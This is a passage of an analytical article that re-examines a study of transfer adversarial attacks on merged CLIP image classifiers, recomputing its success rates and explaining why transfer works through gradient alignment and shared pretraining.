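| TI-FGSM | 35 | 18 | 79 | 67 |

The paper's claim of a relative transfer rate above 95% therefore applies specifically to NI-FGSM. Across all five gradient attacks, the rate exceeds 95% in 28 of the 70 combinations of attack, dataset and surrogate.

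TI-FGSM did worst, although it was designed for transfer attacks. With the pretrained surrogate, its relative rates run from 5.3% on handwritten digits to 66.0% on textures. This is partly because the attack is weaker even against the surrogate itself. It changed the pretrained model's own answers 61% of the time on average, compared with 75% for NI-FGSM. TI-FGSM also blurs the gradient, which removes fine detail. That may do more harm than good when the surrogate and the target have the same architecture and the fine detail carries over.

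The choice of attack made a large difference on handwritten digits. With the pretrained model as the surrogate, I-FGSM, which takes ten small steps, fooled that model 93% of the time but the merged models only 4% of the time. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled the merged models 87% of the time. I-FGSM probably fits the perturbation too closely to the surrogate for it to work well on a different model.

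The weaker attacks' results should give a model's owner little reassurance, because the attacker chooses which attack to use. With the pretrained surrogate, NI-FGSM is the best choice on every dataset except handwritten digits, where FGSM does much better. Using the best attack for each dataset would raise the average success rate from 67% to 71%.

### Targeted attacks

Gangwal and Sharma also used NI-FGSM for targeted attacks and picked the target labels at random. Here the two surrogates gave opposite results.

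With a component as the surrogate, the relative rate averaged 80.55%, ranging from 57% for traffic signs to nearly 100% for handwritten digits. The attacks almost always succeeded on the components, so the absolute success rate on the merged models was also about 80%. An attacker with the traffic-sign component could make a merged model classify one sign as another of their choosing more than half the time.

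With the pretrained surrogate, the average relative rate was 0.14%. The attack produced the chosen label on the surrogate between 75% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the dataset, but it never succeeded more than 0.29% of the time on the merged models. Gangwal and Sharma credit merging with stopping the attack, though the unmerged components resisted it just as well.

The near-zero figures are lower than chance would produce. EuroSAT has ten classes, and the weight-averaged model mislabels about 28% of the images. If those errors fall evenly across the nine wrong labels, about 3% of all images should get the attacker's label by chance, but the reported success rate is 0.11%. The scoring was probably stricter than a simple match with the attacker's label, so the figures are better evidence that the attack rarely works than of its exact success rate.

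### Attacks without a matching surrogate

So far, the attacker's model has had the same architecture as the merged model and started from the same pretrained weights. Gangwal and Sharma relaxed these assumptions in two further experiments.

In the first experiment, the attacker had no surrogate and used Square Attack, which works only if the service returns its scores and not just a label. The attack changed the merged models' answers 85.0% of the time on average. Its success rate was at least 80% in 43 of the 56 combinations of merged model and dataset.

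These results seem to rest on very few images. Every success rate for textures is a multiple of 1/9 (55.56%, 66.67% or 77.78%). The rates for cars are all multiples of 1/40, and those for handwritten digits are all multiples of 1/50. This pattern fits a test on about 1% of the available images, such as 50 of the 5,000 digits in half of the MNIST test set. If so, the texture results come from nine images, and each image moves the rate by 11 percentage points. The house-number results seem to come from about 130 images, the largest sample, and range from 80% to 95%. That is enough to show that the attack works, but not to rank the merging methods.

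Square Attack did better on average than transfer from the pretrained model, but it is much easier to detect. Although a transfer attack can succeed with a single submission, Square Attack requires submitting hundreds of slightly different versions of one picture, which gives the model's owner a chance to notice and block the attacker.

In the second experiment, the attacker doesn't know the architecture and uses a CLIP model based on ResNet-50, a network that scans an image with small filters instead of dividing it into patches as ViT-B/32 does. Gangwal and Sharma tried both the pretrained ResNet-50 and copies that they fine-tuned for each dataset, and attacked the same eight merged models with NI-FGSM. Here are the averages, next to those for the matching surrogates:

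| Surrogate | Success on itself (%) | Success on merged models (%) | Mean relative rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, pretrained | 75 | 67 | 100 |
| ViT-B/32, component | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 65 | 40 | 89 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 54 | 59 | 114 |

The relative rate is an average of the seven datasets' rates, so it doesn't equal the ratio of the averages beside it.

Gangwal and Sharma conclude from the 114% that an attack from a different architecture could be even more effective than a white-box attack. But the white-box attack in that comparison was on the fine-tuned ResNet-50, and it worked only 54% of the time. In absolute terms, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 was a much worse surrogate than a component, with a success rate on the merged models of 59% compared with 95%. The pretrained ResNet-50 was also worse than the pretrained ViT-B/32, with 40% compared with 67%.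 The pretrained ResNet-50's results varied widely between datasets. Its attacks changed the merged models' answers 61% of the time on satellite images and 7% of the time on handwritten digits, and its median relative rate was 57.7%.

These results suggest that an owner gains some protection by keeping the architecture secret, though an attack that works 40% or 59% of the time is still a serious threat. They don't show how much of that protection comes from the architecture alone, because the fine-tuned ResNet-50 has a different design from the component models and was also never part of the merge. A ViT-B/32 model fine-tuned for the same task but left out of the merge would separate the two effects, and the study didn't include one. Testing such a model would also cover a common kind of attacker, someone who knows what a service does and trains their own model to do the same thing.

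### Publication and later work

The study is still a preprint, as far as public records show. Sharma's home page lists it as under review for the 2026 edition of AsiaCCS, the conference that accepted the poster. That edition took place in June, and the paper is not among the talks in AsiaCCS's *Full Program* (2026), which omits poster titles. IIIT Hyderabad's list of Gangwal's recent publications includes the earlier poster but not this paper. This doesn't count against the results, but no reviewers are known to have approved them.

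No independent replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The pretrained model and all seven datasets are public, so repeating the experiment would take fairly few resources. A replication could also try smaller perturbation budgets and several sets of components, which would show how much the results depend on these eight merged models.

Later research on the security of merged models has mostly studied other attacks. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) uses the same CLIP model and five of the same datasets, but it tests a defence against backdoors, so its success rates don't measure transfer attacks. The closest extension, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), studies language models. It reports that attacks transfer well between merged models built from the same pretrained model, and much less well to merged models built from a different one.

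## Is a merged model easier or harder to attack than the separate models it replaces?

Merged models are easier to fool than their separate components when the attacker has only the public CLIP model. If the attacker has the right component, a merged model is slightly harder to fool than that component. The first effect is much larger, though it shrinks when the attacker uses a better attack.

Whether merging did any harm depends on what the owner would have run instead, so a high transfer rate alone can't settle the question. Gangwal and Sharma claim that merging increases the threat, but none of their statistical tests compares a merged model with an unmerged one. Their tables do include results for the same attacks on the separate components, and the comparisons below are calculated from their published figures.

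### The comparison for one dataset

Take traffic signs, with PGD as the attack. These are the attack success rates on every model that Gangwal and Sharma tested:

| Model under attack | Attacker holds the pretrained model (%) | Attacker holds the traffic-sign component (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 81.48 | 81.46 |
| Traffic-sign component | 6.31 | 99.31 |
| Weight averaging | 73.91 | 93.50 |
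| Task arithmetic | 39.25 | 93.30 |
| TIES-Merging | 55.59 | 95.08 |
| AdaMerging | 57.15 | 94.79 |
| Weight averaging with surgery | 64.19 | 95.98 |
| Task arithmetic with surgery | 25.64 | 90.61 |
| TIES-Merging with surgery | 46.89 | 95.95 |
| AdaMerging with surgery | 47.78 | 96.26 |

When the owner runs the traffic-sign component on its own, an attacker with only the public CLIP model changes the component's answer 6% of the time. If the owner switches to a merged model, the same attacker succeeds between 26% and 74% of the time, so the service becomes much easier to attack.

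In the right-hand column, the attacker has an exact copy of the component. If the service runs that component unmerged, the attacker has white-box access and the attack almost never fails. Merging lowers the success rate by 3 to 9 percentage points, which is a real reduction but leaves the service highly vulnerable.

### Averages over the seven datasets

The other datasets mostly show the same pattern. These are the average success rates for PGD:

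| Model under attack | Pretrained surrogate (%) | Component surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate components | 29.2 | 97.2 |
| Weight averaging | 75.3 | 92.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 46.1 | 91.6 |
| TIES-Merging | 62.1 | 92.8 |
| AdaMerging | 58.7 | 94.1 |

With the pretrained surrogate, the merged model was easier to fool than the component in 53 of the 56 combinations of dataset and merged model, including the versions with surgery. The three exceptions all involve task arithmetic, two on cars and one on textures. With the component as the surrogate, the merged model was harder to fool in all 56 combinations, often by less than one point.

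### A better attack narrows the gap

PGD transfers less well than NI-FGSM, and a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. Here is the same comparison for all five gradient attacks, with the eight merged models averaged:

| Attack | Pretrained surrogate: components (%) | Pretrained surrogate: merged models (%) | Component surrogate: components (%) | Component surrogate: merged models (%) |
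|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM | 50 | 67 | 98 | 95 |
| PGD | 29 | 57 | 97 | 94 |
| FGSM | 33 | 48 | 70 | 66 |
| I-FGSM | 26 | 51 | 95 | 89 |
| TI-FGSM | 7 | 18 | 85 | 67 |

The gap has the same direction for every attack, but with the pretrained surrogate it is 28 points for PGD and only about 16 for NI-FGSM (subtracting the rounded figures gives 17).

Results from a single attack can be misleading, as the results on handwritten digits show. PGD examples built on the pretrained model changed the digit component's answer only 1.5% of the time, which makes the component look almost immune. FGSM, a cruder attack, changed it 92% of the time, compared with an average of 87% for the merged models. If the attacker uses the most successful attack for each dataset, the average success rate is about 60% on the components and 71% on the merged models, so merging still raises it, but by about 11 points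 rather than 28.

Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, had an average success rate of 82% on the components and 85% on the merged models. The merged figures seem to rest on very few images, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that merged models are not much more fragile in general. Their extra vulnerability to transfer attacks probably comes mostly from their similarity to a model the attacker already has.

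### Which effect matters more to an owner?

An owner doesn't know which surrogate an attacker will have. Suppose that a share p of attackers hold the right component and the rest hold only the pretrained model, and that they all use NI-FGSM. Merging reduces the attack success rate by 2.8 points for the first group and raises it by 16.2 for the second. It therefore makes attacks less successful overall only if

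2.8p > 16.2(1 − p), or p > 0.85

Merging would help against these attacks only if attackers nearly always had a copy of the component. That might be the case when the owner downloads a popular model with an obvious purpose. If the owner fine-tunes the components privately and never releases them, attackers have no copy, and merging has only drawbacks as a defense against these attacks.

Merging is an improvement, however, for an owner who would otherwise run the plain CLIP model. CLIP is publicly available, so the attack on it is a white-box attack, and NI-FGSM succeeds 75% of the time. The same adversarial examples succeed 67% of the time on merged models, which are also far more accurate.

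### How the poster and the paper reached opposite conclusions

Gangwal and Sharma compared the merged model with the surrogate in both their August 2025 poster and the longer paper a month later, but they judged the comparison differently. In the poster, they counted it in favour of merging if an attack did no better on the merged model than on the surrogate. In the paper, they counted it against merging if the attack did nearly as well on the merged model. An attack that works 97% of the time on the surrogate and 94% of the time on the merged model would therefore count in favour of merging by the first criterion and against it by the second.

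The later data mostly reproduce the earlier result. In the PGD results, the attack success rate is no higher on the merged model than on the surrogate in 97 of 112 cases (87%). In the poster, this was true in 46 of 48 cases (96%). Eight of the 15 exceptions in the later data come from the textures dataset, where the attack on the pretrained model worked unusually poorly.

Gangwal and Sharma overstate this evidence in their poster's slides when they write that merging was "shown to reduce success of attack" in most cases. When the surrogate is a component, it is also the model the owner would have run without merging, so the comparison is fair and the reduction is real but small. When the surrogate is the pretrained model, the comparison is irrelevant to an owner of fine-tuned components, and comparing the merged model with those components reverses the conclusion.

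The paper's stronger claim, that merging increases the risk of transfer attacks, holds for attackers who have the pretrained model but not for those who have the component model. The attackers in the paper's own example, an image moderation service, have the component model.

### Counting answers that were already wrong

Gangwal and Sharma's study counts a changed label as a success even when the model's original label was already wrong, but researchers disagree about whether it should. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that papers often require the model to classify the original image correctly, but that some accept any change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) takes the stricter approach and calculates the success rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the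 attack.

The choice makes little difference when two models are about equally accurate. It could make a large difference here, because the weight-averaged model is about 66% accurate and the components about 93%. A model with low confidence on an image may switch from one wrong answer to another after a small change to the image. This would raise the attack success rate against the merged model without lowering its accuracy.

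The published figures limit how much of the gap this can explain. PGD examples built on the pretrained model left the weight-averaged model's answer unchanged on 26.09% of the traffic signs. Without an attack, that model is right about 53.02% of them. Even if every unchanged answer was a correct one, at most

26.09 / 53.02 = 49%

of its correct answers survived, so it lost at least 51% of them. The traffic-sign component changed its answer on only 6.31% of the signs and is normally right about 98.73%, so it lost at most 6% of its correct answers. Already-wrong answers can't account for a difference that large.

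Here are the same limits for all seven datasets, assuming that the published accuracies also hold for the images under attack:

| Dataset | Component: most it can have lost (%) | Weight averaging: least it can have lost (%) | AdaMerging with surgery: least it can have lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 99 | 82 | 77 |
| MNIST | 1 | 62 | 18 |
| EuroSAT | 37 | 75 | 55 |
| GTSRB | 6 | 51 | 40 |
| SVHN | 8 | 60 | 46 |
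| RESISC45 | 32 | 67 | 60 |
| DTD | 57 | 33 | 41 |

On five of the datasets, both merged models must have lost a larger share of their correct answers than the component did. The same is true of the other six merged models on those datasets. The figures for cars and textures are not enough to tell whether the merged models lost a larger share there too.

For NI-FGSM, the same calculation gives a clear answer for all eight merged models only on handwritten digits, traffic signs and house numbers. On digits, an attacker would use FGSM anyway, which works at least as well on the component. So against the best attack in the study, merging clearly increased exposure across all eight methods only on traffic signs and house numbers. It may have done so on other datasets too, but confirming that would require the results for individual images.

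The same problem affects the small protection that merging gives against an attacker who has the component. These attacks need not change an answer that is already wrong, and the merged models give more wrong answers before any attack, so some of the three-point advantage could come from the scoring.

### The 194% result

The relative transfer rate for textures reached 194% because NI-FGSM changed the pretrained model's own answer only 32.66% of the time.

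Gangwal and Sharma's attack changed their pretrained model's answer on 37.77% of the images, which is surprisingly low for CLIP. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) attacked an undefended CLIP model with ten steps of PGD and a budget of only 1/255. The model's accuracy on textures fell from 40.64% to 2.98%, so about 7% of its correct answers survived. Gangwal and Sharma also used ten steps of PGD, but with a budget 16 times as large. Their model normally classifies 43.99% of the images correctly, so even if every change spoiled a correct answer, about 14% of the correct answers survived.

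A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a well-run attack should do at least as well with it. The two studies may differ in details such as image preparation, but the most likely explanation is that the attack on textures was weaker than it could have been. If NI-FGSM had changed the answer on just the 44% of images that the model gets right, the relative rate would have been 144% instead of 194%. A success rate of 90% would have lowered the relative rate to 70%, with no change in the merged models' results.

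Gangwal and Sharma suspect gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists signs that could be used to check this, including black-box attacks that work better than white-box attacks on the same model. The 194% compares attacks on different models, so it isn't evidence of masking by itself.

The right comparison shows no sign of masking on textures. Examples built on the texture component changed the pretrained model's answer only 22.34% of the time, and Square Attack also succeeded less often than the white-box attack. House numbers do show a sign of masking, because the white-box attack succeeded less often (89.87%) than Square Attack (97.62%) or examples built on the house-number component (99.35%).

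Masking is one possible reason. Another, inferred from how the attack works, is that the attack leaves many wrong answers unchanged. The pretrained model misreads about 68% of the house numbers, and examples built on the component could change those wrong answers more easily because they push the image toward some other digit. Scoring only the images that the model reads correctly would help separate the two explanations. Neither explains the textures result well. Even if the attack had left every wrong answer unchanged, it should have changed nearly all of the correct ones, which would put the rate near 43.99%, well above the observed 32.66%.

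### How much the large budget hides

Gangwal and Sharma took their budget of 16/255 from earlier work on transfer attacks, where it is common, but it is very large for CLIP. Xing and colleagues found that a white-box attack with a budget of 1/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 61.51% to 2.70%, and 4/255 cut it to 0.09%. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 with stronger attacks of 100 steps each, and also found that the undefended model failed completely.

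Transfer attacks usually need larger perturbations than white-box attacks, so the larger budget is defensible, but it pushes most success rates for the component surrogate close to 100%. At that level, two models can look alike even if one is much harder to fool. Suppose that at 4/255 an attack fools a component 95% of the time and a merged model 60% of the time. At 16/255, the rates might be 99% and 96%. An owner who saw only the rates at 16/255 would conclude that merging does almost nothing, although it would help against an attacker who has to keep the changes hard to see. Nobody has published the measurements that would show whether this happens.

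For this reason, researchers often plot accuracy against the budget instead of choosing one value. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends such curves because a single success rate gives little idea of how quickly a model fails, and because studies that define success differently are hard to compare. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks that each look for the smallest change that works. It plots the worst result the combination can produce at each budget, so its ranking of defences does not depend on one chosen budget.

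Shifting every pixel by up to 16 steps is a large perturbation, and it might change some labels even if the shifts were random, especially when the model's confidence is already low. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing random noise of the same size as the attack, but Gangwal and Sharma's transfer results have no such control. It's therefore unclear how many of the changed labels come from weaknesses that the models share.

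### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with images that both the merged model and the component model classify correctly, then count how many each gets wrong under attack. Using only these images would remove the effect of the models' different accuracies. The test would repeat the count at several perturbation sizes, perhaps from 1/255 to 16/255, and with random noise of each size.

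The attacks should be stronger and more varied. Carlini and colleagues point out that I-FGSM and PGD differ mainly in PGD's random starting point, so running both adds little. They also note that FGSM was never meant as a serious test of robustness, and they advise checking whether doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, since a ten-step attack may stop too early. The scoring should count the model as fooled on an image if any of the attacks works, because an attacker can try them all.

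The merges need repeating too, because all eight merged models combine the same seven components, fine-tuned from one version of CLIP. Thousands of test images make each success rate precise for those models, but they don't show what would happen with another set of components. A new study could fine-tune every component several times, use more than one network architecture, and vary the number of components. Weight averaging gives each of seven components a weight of one seventh, which keeps the merged model close to CLIP, so a merge of two might behave quite differently.

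Some further models would help to explain any difference that remains:

- A ViT-B/32 model fine-tuned independently for the same task but left out of the merge, which would be a better guide to ordinary risk than either an exact copy or plain CLIP.
- A multitask model trained on all seven public datasets together.
- The merged model itself as the surrogate. A white-box attack on it would show whether merging makes a model more fragile in itself or only easier to reach from models the attacker has.

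The multitask model is the most important of these for testing the claim that merging does harm. If it were as vulnerable as the merged models, the likely cause would be having one network handle seven tasks, and training jointly instead of merging would make an owner no safer. If it resisted attacks crafted on the pretrained model as well as the separate models do, the extra vulnerability would come from merging.

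## Why do attacks built on the original models also fool the merged one?

A merged model inherits most of its responses to small changes in an image from the pretrained model and the components. A change that an attacker designs to fool one of those models therefore often fools the merged model too.

Studies of separately trained models show that attacks transfer when two models' gradients point in similar directions or their decision boundaries lie close together. Studies of merging show that averaging weights roughly averages what the models compute, so the merged model keeps whatever they have in common.

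### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of an attack's strength carries over from a surrogate to a target. Write g_S and g_T for the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the pixels. If the perturbation δ is small, the target's loss rises by about

increase ≈ δ · g_T

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The attacker can't compute g_T and uses g_S instead. Suppose that the budget ε limits the overall length of δ. The best perturbation for the surrogate is then a step of length ε along its own gradient:

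δ = ε · g_S / |g_S|

Substituting this into the first formula gives the effect on the target:

increase ≈ ε · (g_S · g_T) / |g_S| = ε · |g_T| · cos(g_S, g_T)

A white-box attacker would step along g_T itself and raise the loss by ε · |g_T|. The transfer attack therefore raises the loss by that amount times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.5, the transfer attack needs about twice the budget to raise the loss as much as the white-box attack.

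The formula also includes the length of the target's gradient, |g_T|. If two targets are equally well aligned with a surrogate, the attack does more harm to the one that is more sensitive to changes in its input.

Gangwal and Sharma limit the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's overall length, so alignment is measured slightly differently. With FGSM, a pixel helps the attack if the two gradients have the same sign there and hurts it otherwise. If the signs agree on pixels that account for 70% of the target gradient's total size, the attack achieves 70% − 30% = 40% of the white-box increase.

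Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on small models that told handwritten 8s from 9s or detected malicious Android apps. The models included logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks with two hidden layers. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations, and transfer attacks between them came closer to the white-box error rate. Simpler surrogates worked better on average because their loss changes more smoothly. On a jagged loss surface, an attack can settle on a peak that exists only in the surrogate. This may have happened to I-FGSM on handwritten digits in Gangwal and Sharma's study.

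Those results are correlations, but one defence adds evidence that gradient alignment is a cause of transfer. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes training a model so that its gradients are nearly perpendicular to those of a reference model. The trained models resisted transfer attacks significantly better than ordinary ones.

### Why weak alignment can be enough

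*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) seems to contradict this account. It compared five larger networks trained on ImageNet photographs and found that their gradients were orthogonal to each other, so by the formula almost nothing should have transferred. Yet one-step examples built on one of the networks, VGG-16, reduced the accuracy of the other four to between 7% and 20% on images that all five had originally classified correctly.

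Attacks transfer partly because the perturbations are large. In the linear approximation, an attacker with alignment c needs 1/c times the white-box budget. Xing and colleagues nearly destroyed CLIP's accuracy with a white-box budget of 1/255, while Gangwal and Sharma allowed 16/255. If the approximation held over that distance, an alignment of 1/16, or about 0.06, would be enough. Gradients with that alignment are nearly perpendicular but still aligned far better than chance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

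The gradient at the original image also gives little information about what happens further away. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports that gradients were more similar from model to model at the decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, than at the original images. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their networks' boundaries aligned well even though the gradients did not.

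Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close two models' decision boundaries are. For a neural network that read handwritten digits, an adversarial perturbation needed an average length of 1.64 to reach the boundary. In the same direction, a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first. A perturbation of about 1.96 would therefore typically cross both, and the attack allowed perturbations of up to 5. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still too small to stop the attack.

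The attacker also has many directions to choose from. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, when the loss is approximated as linear, an attack that needs only a fraction α of the largest possible increase in loss can use up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions. If a quarter of the maximum is enough, there are up to 16. In simple networks trained on digits, they found an average of 44 such directions that fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of them also fooled the target. In convolutional networks, which are closer to the models people use for images, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only two of those also fooled the target.

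Attacks do not always transfer, though. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digits dataset on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. Two models can both be accurate and easy to fool without learning the similar boundaries that let an attack transfer.

A common architecture doesn't guarantee transfer either. Liu and colleagues tested five networks, three of which were ResNets of different depths. Examples built on one ResNet did not fool another reliably more often than examples built on VGG-16 did. These networks had been trained separately, whereas a merged model shares both an architecture and a starting point with its components. The comparison suggests that the starting point matters more.

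Boundaries also help explain why targeted attacks are harder. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the region for its current label, in any direction that works. A targeted attack has to move it into the region for one particular label, so the two models' boundaries must match in more detail. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples built on a single network almost never produced the chosen label on another. Gangwal and Sharma found the same when the surrogate was the pretrained model, but targeted examples built on a component model, which had learned the task's boundaries, usually transferred.

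### An averaged model behaves roughly like an ensemble

Researchers who work on merging have studied how loss changes along the line between two models' weights. Two models with about the same loss on a task have *linear mode connectivity* if every point on that line has about the same loss too. Wortsman and colleagues plotted a similar pattern, a low-error basin with the best point between the models.

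Linear mode connectivity can't explain merges across tasks, because a traffic-sign model and a texture model don't have the same loss on either task. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a property that does extend to different tasks. Write f(θ) for the features that a model with weights θ computes at some layer. For two models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and any mixing proportion α between 0 and 1, *cross-task linearity* means that at every layer

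f(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αf(θ₁) + (1 − α)f(θ₂)

Mixing two models' weights and running the merged model gives roughly the same features as running both models and mixing their features. When the weights are averaged equally (α = ½), the merged model's features are roughly the average of the two models' features.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing the merged model's features on test images with the average of the two fine-tuned models' features. The two nearly matched in direction and length, although the fine-tuned models' own features clearly differed from each other. The networks tested were trained on rotated digits and on separate groups of CIFAR-100 classes. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the weights of several ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on the same dataset, and the merged model's features were again close to the average of the separate models' features.

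Pretraining seems to produce cross-task linearity. In experiments with a small image network, the property grew stronger with more pretraining and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data. Similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. This suggests that the component models' weights mix smoothly because the models share a common origin.

At the output layer, cross-task linearity makes a weight-averaged model approximately an ensemble of its components, and the gradient of an averaged score is the average of the separate gradients. Suppose each component's gradient has a part s that all the components share and a part u of its own:

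g₁ = s + u₁, g₂ = s + u₂, …, g_T = s + u_T

The gradient of the average is then

s + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T) / T

Averaging keeps the part that all components share at full size and shrinks each component's own part to 1/T, where T is the number of components. With seven components, an attack that exploits something only one of them has loses six sevenths of its effect, while an attack on the shared part loses none. Averaging can therefore dilute a planted trigger and still preserve a weakness that every component inherited from CLIP.

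Researchers who build ensembles for security try to make this shared part small. *TRS* (2021), for instance, proposes reducing transfer by using ensemble members with diverse gradients and smooth responses. Merging tends to keep the shared part large, since it works best when the components have a common origin.

The ensemble picture also suggests why merging makes a model more vulnerable to attackers who have only the pretrained model. Only one of the seven components was trained on traffic signs. The other six were trained on cars, textures and so on, and may still respond to traffic signs much as CLIP does. If so, six-sevenths of the average comes from components that an attack on CLIP is likely to fool. Running the traffic-sign component alone avoids their influence. This is an inference, and testing it would require attacking each component on the other components' tasks.

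The approximation may not hold for perturbed images, because Zhou and colleagues measured features on ordinary ones, and two models can agree closely on those and still react differently to a perturbation. Their main tests across tasks also used pairs of models. They proved that the result extends to larger groups, but the proof assumes that if models A and B have the property, and B and C have it, then A and C do too.

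Task arithmetic stretches the picture further. Rewriting its formula for seven components gives

θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ₇) = the average of θ₀ + 7λτ₁, …, θ₀ + 7λτ₇

When λ = 1/7, the models on the right side of the formula are the components themselves. When λ = 0.3, each task vector is 2.1 times as long as in the real component, so the merged model resembles an ensemble of exaggerated components that nobody trained. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the two-model version of this formula, but they used λ = 0.4 for each pair, which makes no task vector longer than in the real component.

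### A linear example

A simple example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how these effects combine. Suppose each model gives an image x the score w · x, where w is the model's list of weights. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is w, so the angle between two models' weights is also the angle between their gradients. Averaging the weights also averages the scores exactly.

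Suppose the pretrained weights have length 1 and seven task vectors each have length 3, all perpendicular to one another. Each component model, which is the pretrained weights plus one task vector, then has length √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, and its cosine with the pretrained model is 1/3.16 = 0.32.

Averaging keeps the pretrained part at length 1 and shrinks each task vector to length 3/7. Seven perpendicular vectors of that length have a combined length of √7 × 3/7 = 1.13. The merged model's length is √(1² + 1.13²) = 1.51, so its cosine with the pretrained model is 1/1.51 = 0.66.

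Task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 shrinks each task vector only to a length of 0.9. Their combined length is then 2.38, the total length is 2.58, and the cosine is 0.39.

To compare a merged model with a component, multiply the parts they share and divide by both lengths. For the average, this is (1 × 1 + 3 × 3/7) / (3.16 × 1.51) = 0.48. These are all the cosines:

| Model under attack | Attacker holds the pretrained model | Attacker holds one component |
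|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| That component | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Weight averaging | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Averaging undoes much of the movement away from the pretrained model, because it preserves the weights the models share while their task vectors (the changes made by fine-tuning) partly cancel. Of the three models an owner might run, the fine-tuned component is the least vulnerable to an attacker who has the pretrained model, and the average is the most vulnerable. If the attacker has that fine-tuned component instead, both merges are less vulnerable than the component itself.

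The order in the first column depends on λ but not on the choice of length 3. With seven components, λ must be below 1/√7, or about 0.38, for the task arithmetic model to be closer to the pretrained model than a component is.

The number of components also matters. The average of two has a cosine of 0.43 with the pretrained model, and the average of 20 has 0.83. For task arithmetic with λ fixed at 0.3, the cosine instead falls from 0.62 with two components to 0.24 with 20, though an owner would probably choose a smaller λ for a larger merge. Gangwal and Sharma always merged seven components, so their results don't test this prediction.

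They do test the order in the first column. These are the success rates of NI-FGSM with the pretrained model as the surrogate, next to the accuracy that each component gained from fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Accuracy gained (points) | Component (%) | Task arithmetic (%) | Weight averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 18.0 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 92.2 |
| RESISC45 | 35.3 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| DTD | 35.4 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 71.3 |
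| MNIST | 51.4 | 21.4 | 44.7 | 72.0 |
| EuroSAT | 54.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 79.8 |
| SVHN | 65.8 | 20.2 | 55.6 | 65.1 |
| GTSRB | 66.1 | 30.5 | 59.1 | 74.8 |

On six of the seven datasets, the fine-tuned component is the hardest to fool, followed by the task arithmetic merge and then the weight-averaged one, as in the example. The exception is Cars, where fine-tuning improved accuracy least. In general, components that gained more accuracy were harder to fool with attacks built on the pretrained model, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed them more. The satellite image dataset, EuroSAT, doesn't fit this pattern.

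The example also predicts that the two merges will differ little when the attacker has the component, with cosines of 0.48 and 0.45. The measured success rates average 93.6% for weight averaging and 93.5% for task arithmetic. Success rates can be this high even with a cosine below one half, because the budget was many times what a white-box attack on CLIP needs.

The example clearly fails to match the experiments in one respect. In it, the pretrained model is a better surrogate for the weight-averaged model than a component is (0.66 against 0.48), but in the experiments the pretrained model was much worse, with an average success rate of 76% against the component's 94%. The example treats every task vector as equally important to every image, but on traffic signs, the traffic-sign task vector probably matters much more than the rest.

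If the other six components had no effect on traffic signs, the traffic-sign component's slight lead over the pretrained model as a surrogate for task arithmetic (0.45 against 0.39) would grow (0.87 against 0.74), which is closer to the experiments. For weight averaging, the pretrained model would still be the better surrogate (0.92 against 0.66), so this correction can't be the full explanation. The pretrained model's low accuracy may also contribute. Its gradient shows how to raise its loss on the correct label, but where it doesn't recognise that label, the gradient may be a poor guide to fooling a model that does.

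Real networks differ from the example in other ways. Their gradients change from image to image, and the angle between two networks' weights doesn't determine the angle between their gradients. Task vectors can overlap or change the same weight in opposite directions, which is the problem TIES-Merging tries to fix. An attack either changes the label or doesn't, so its success rate need not rise in proportion to a cosine. The example is therefore more useful for ranking the models than for estimating the size of the differences between them.

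An attacker could also do better than in the example by using several surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that examples built to fool several networks at once transferred better, and that many targeted examples then transferred too. If a merged model behaves like an ensemble of its components, an attacker who has downloaded several of them could attack that ensemble directly, or average their weights and attack the result. Gangwal and Sharma gave their attacker one surrogate at a time, so their transfer results may understate the threat from an attacker who has several components.

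### From a pretrained model to models fine-tuned from it

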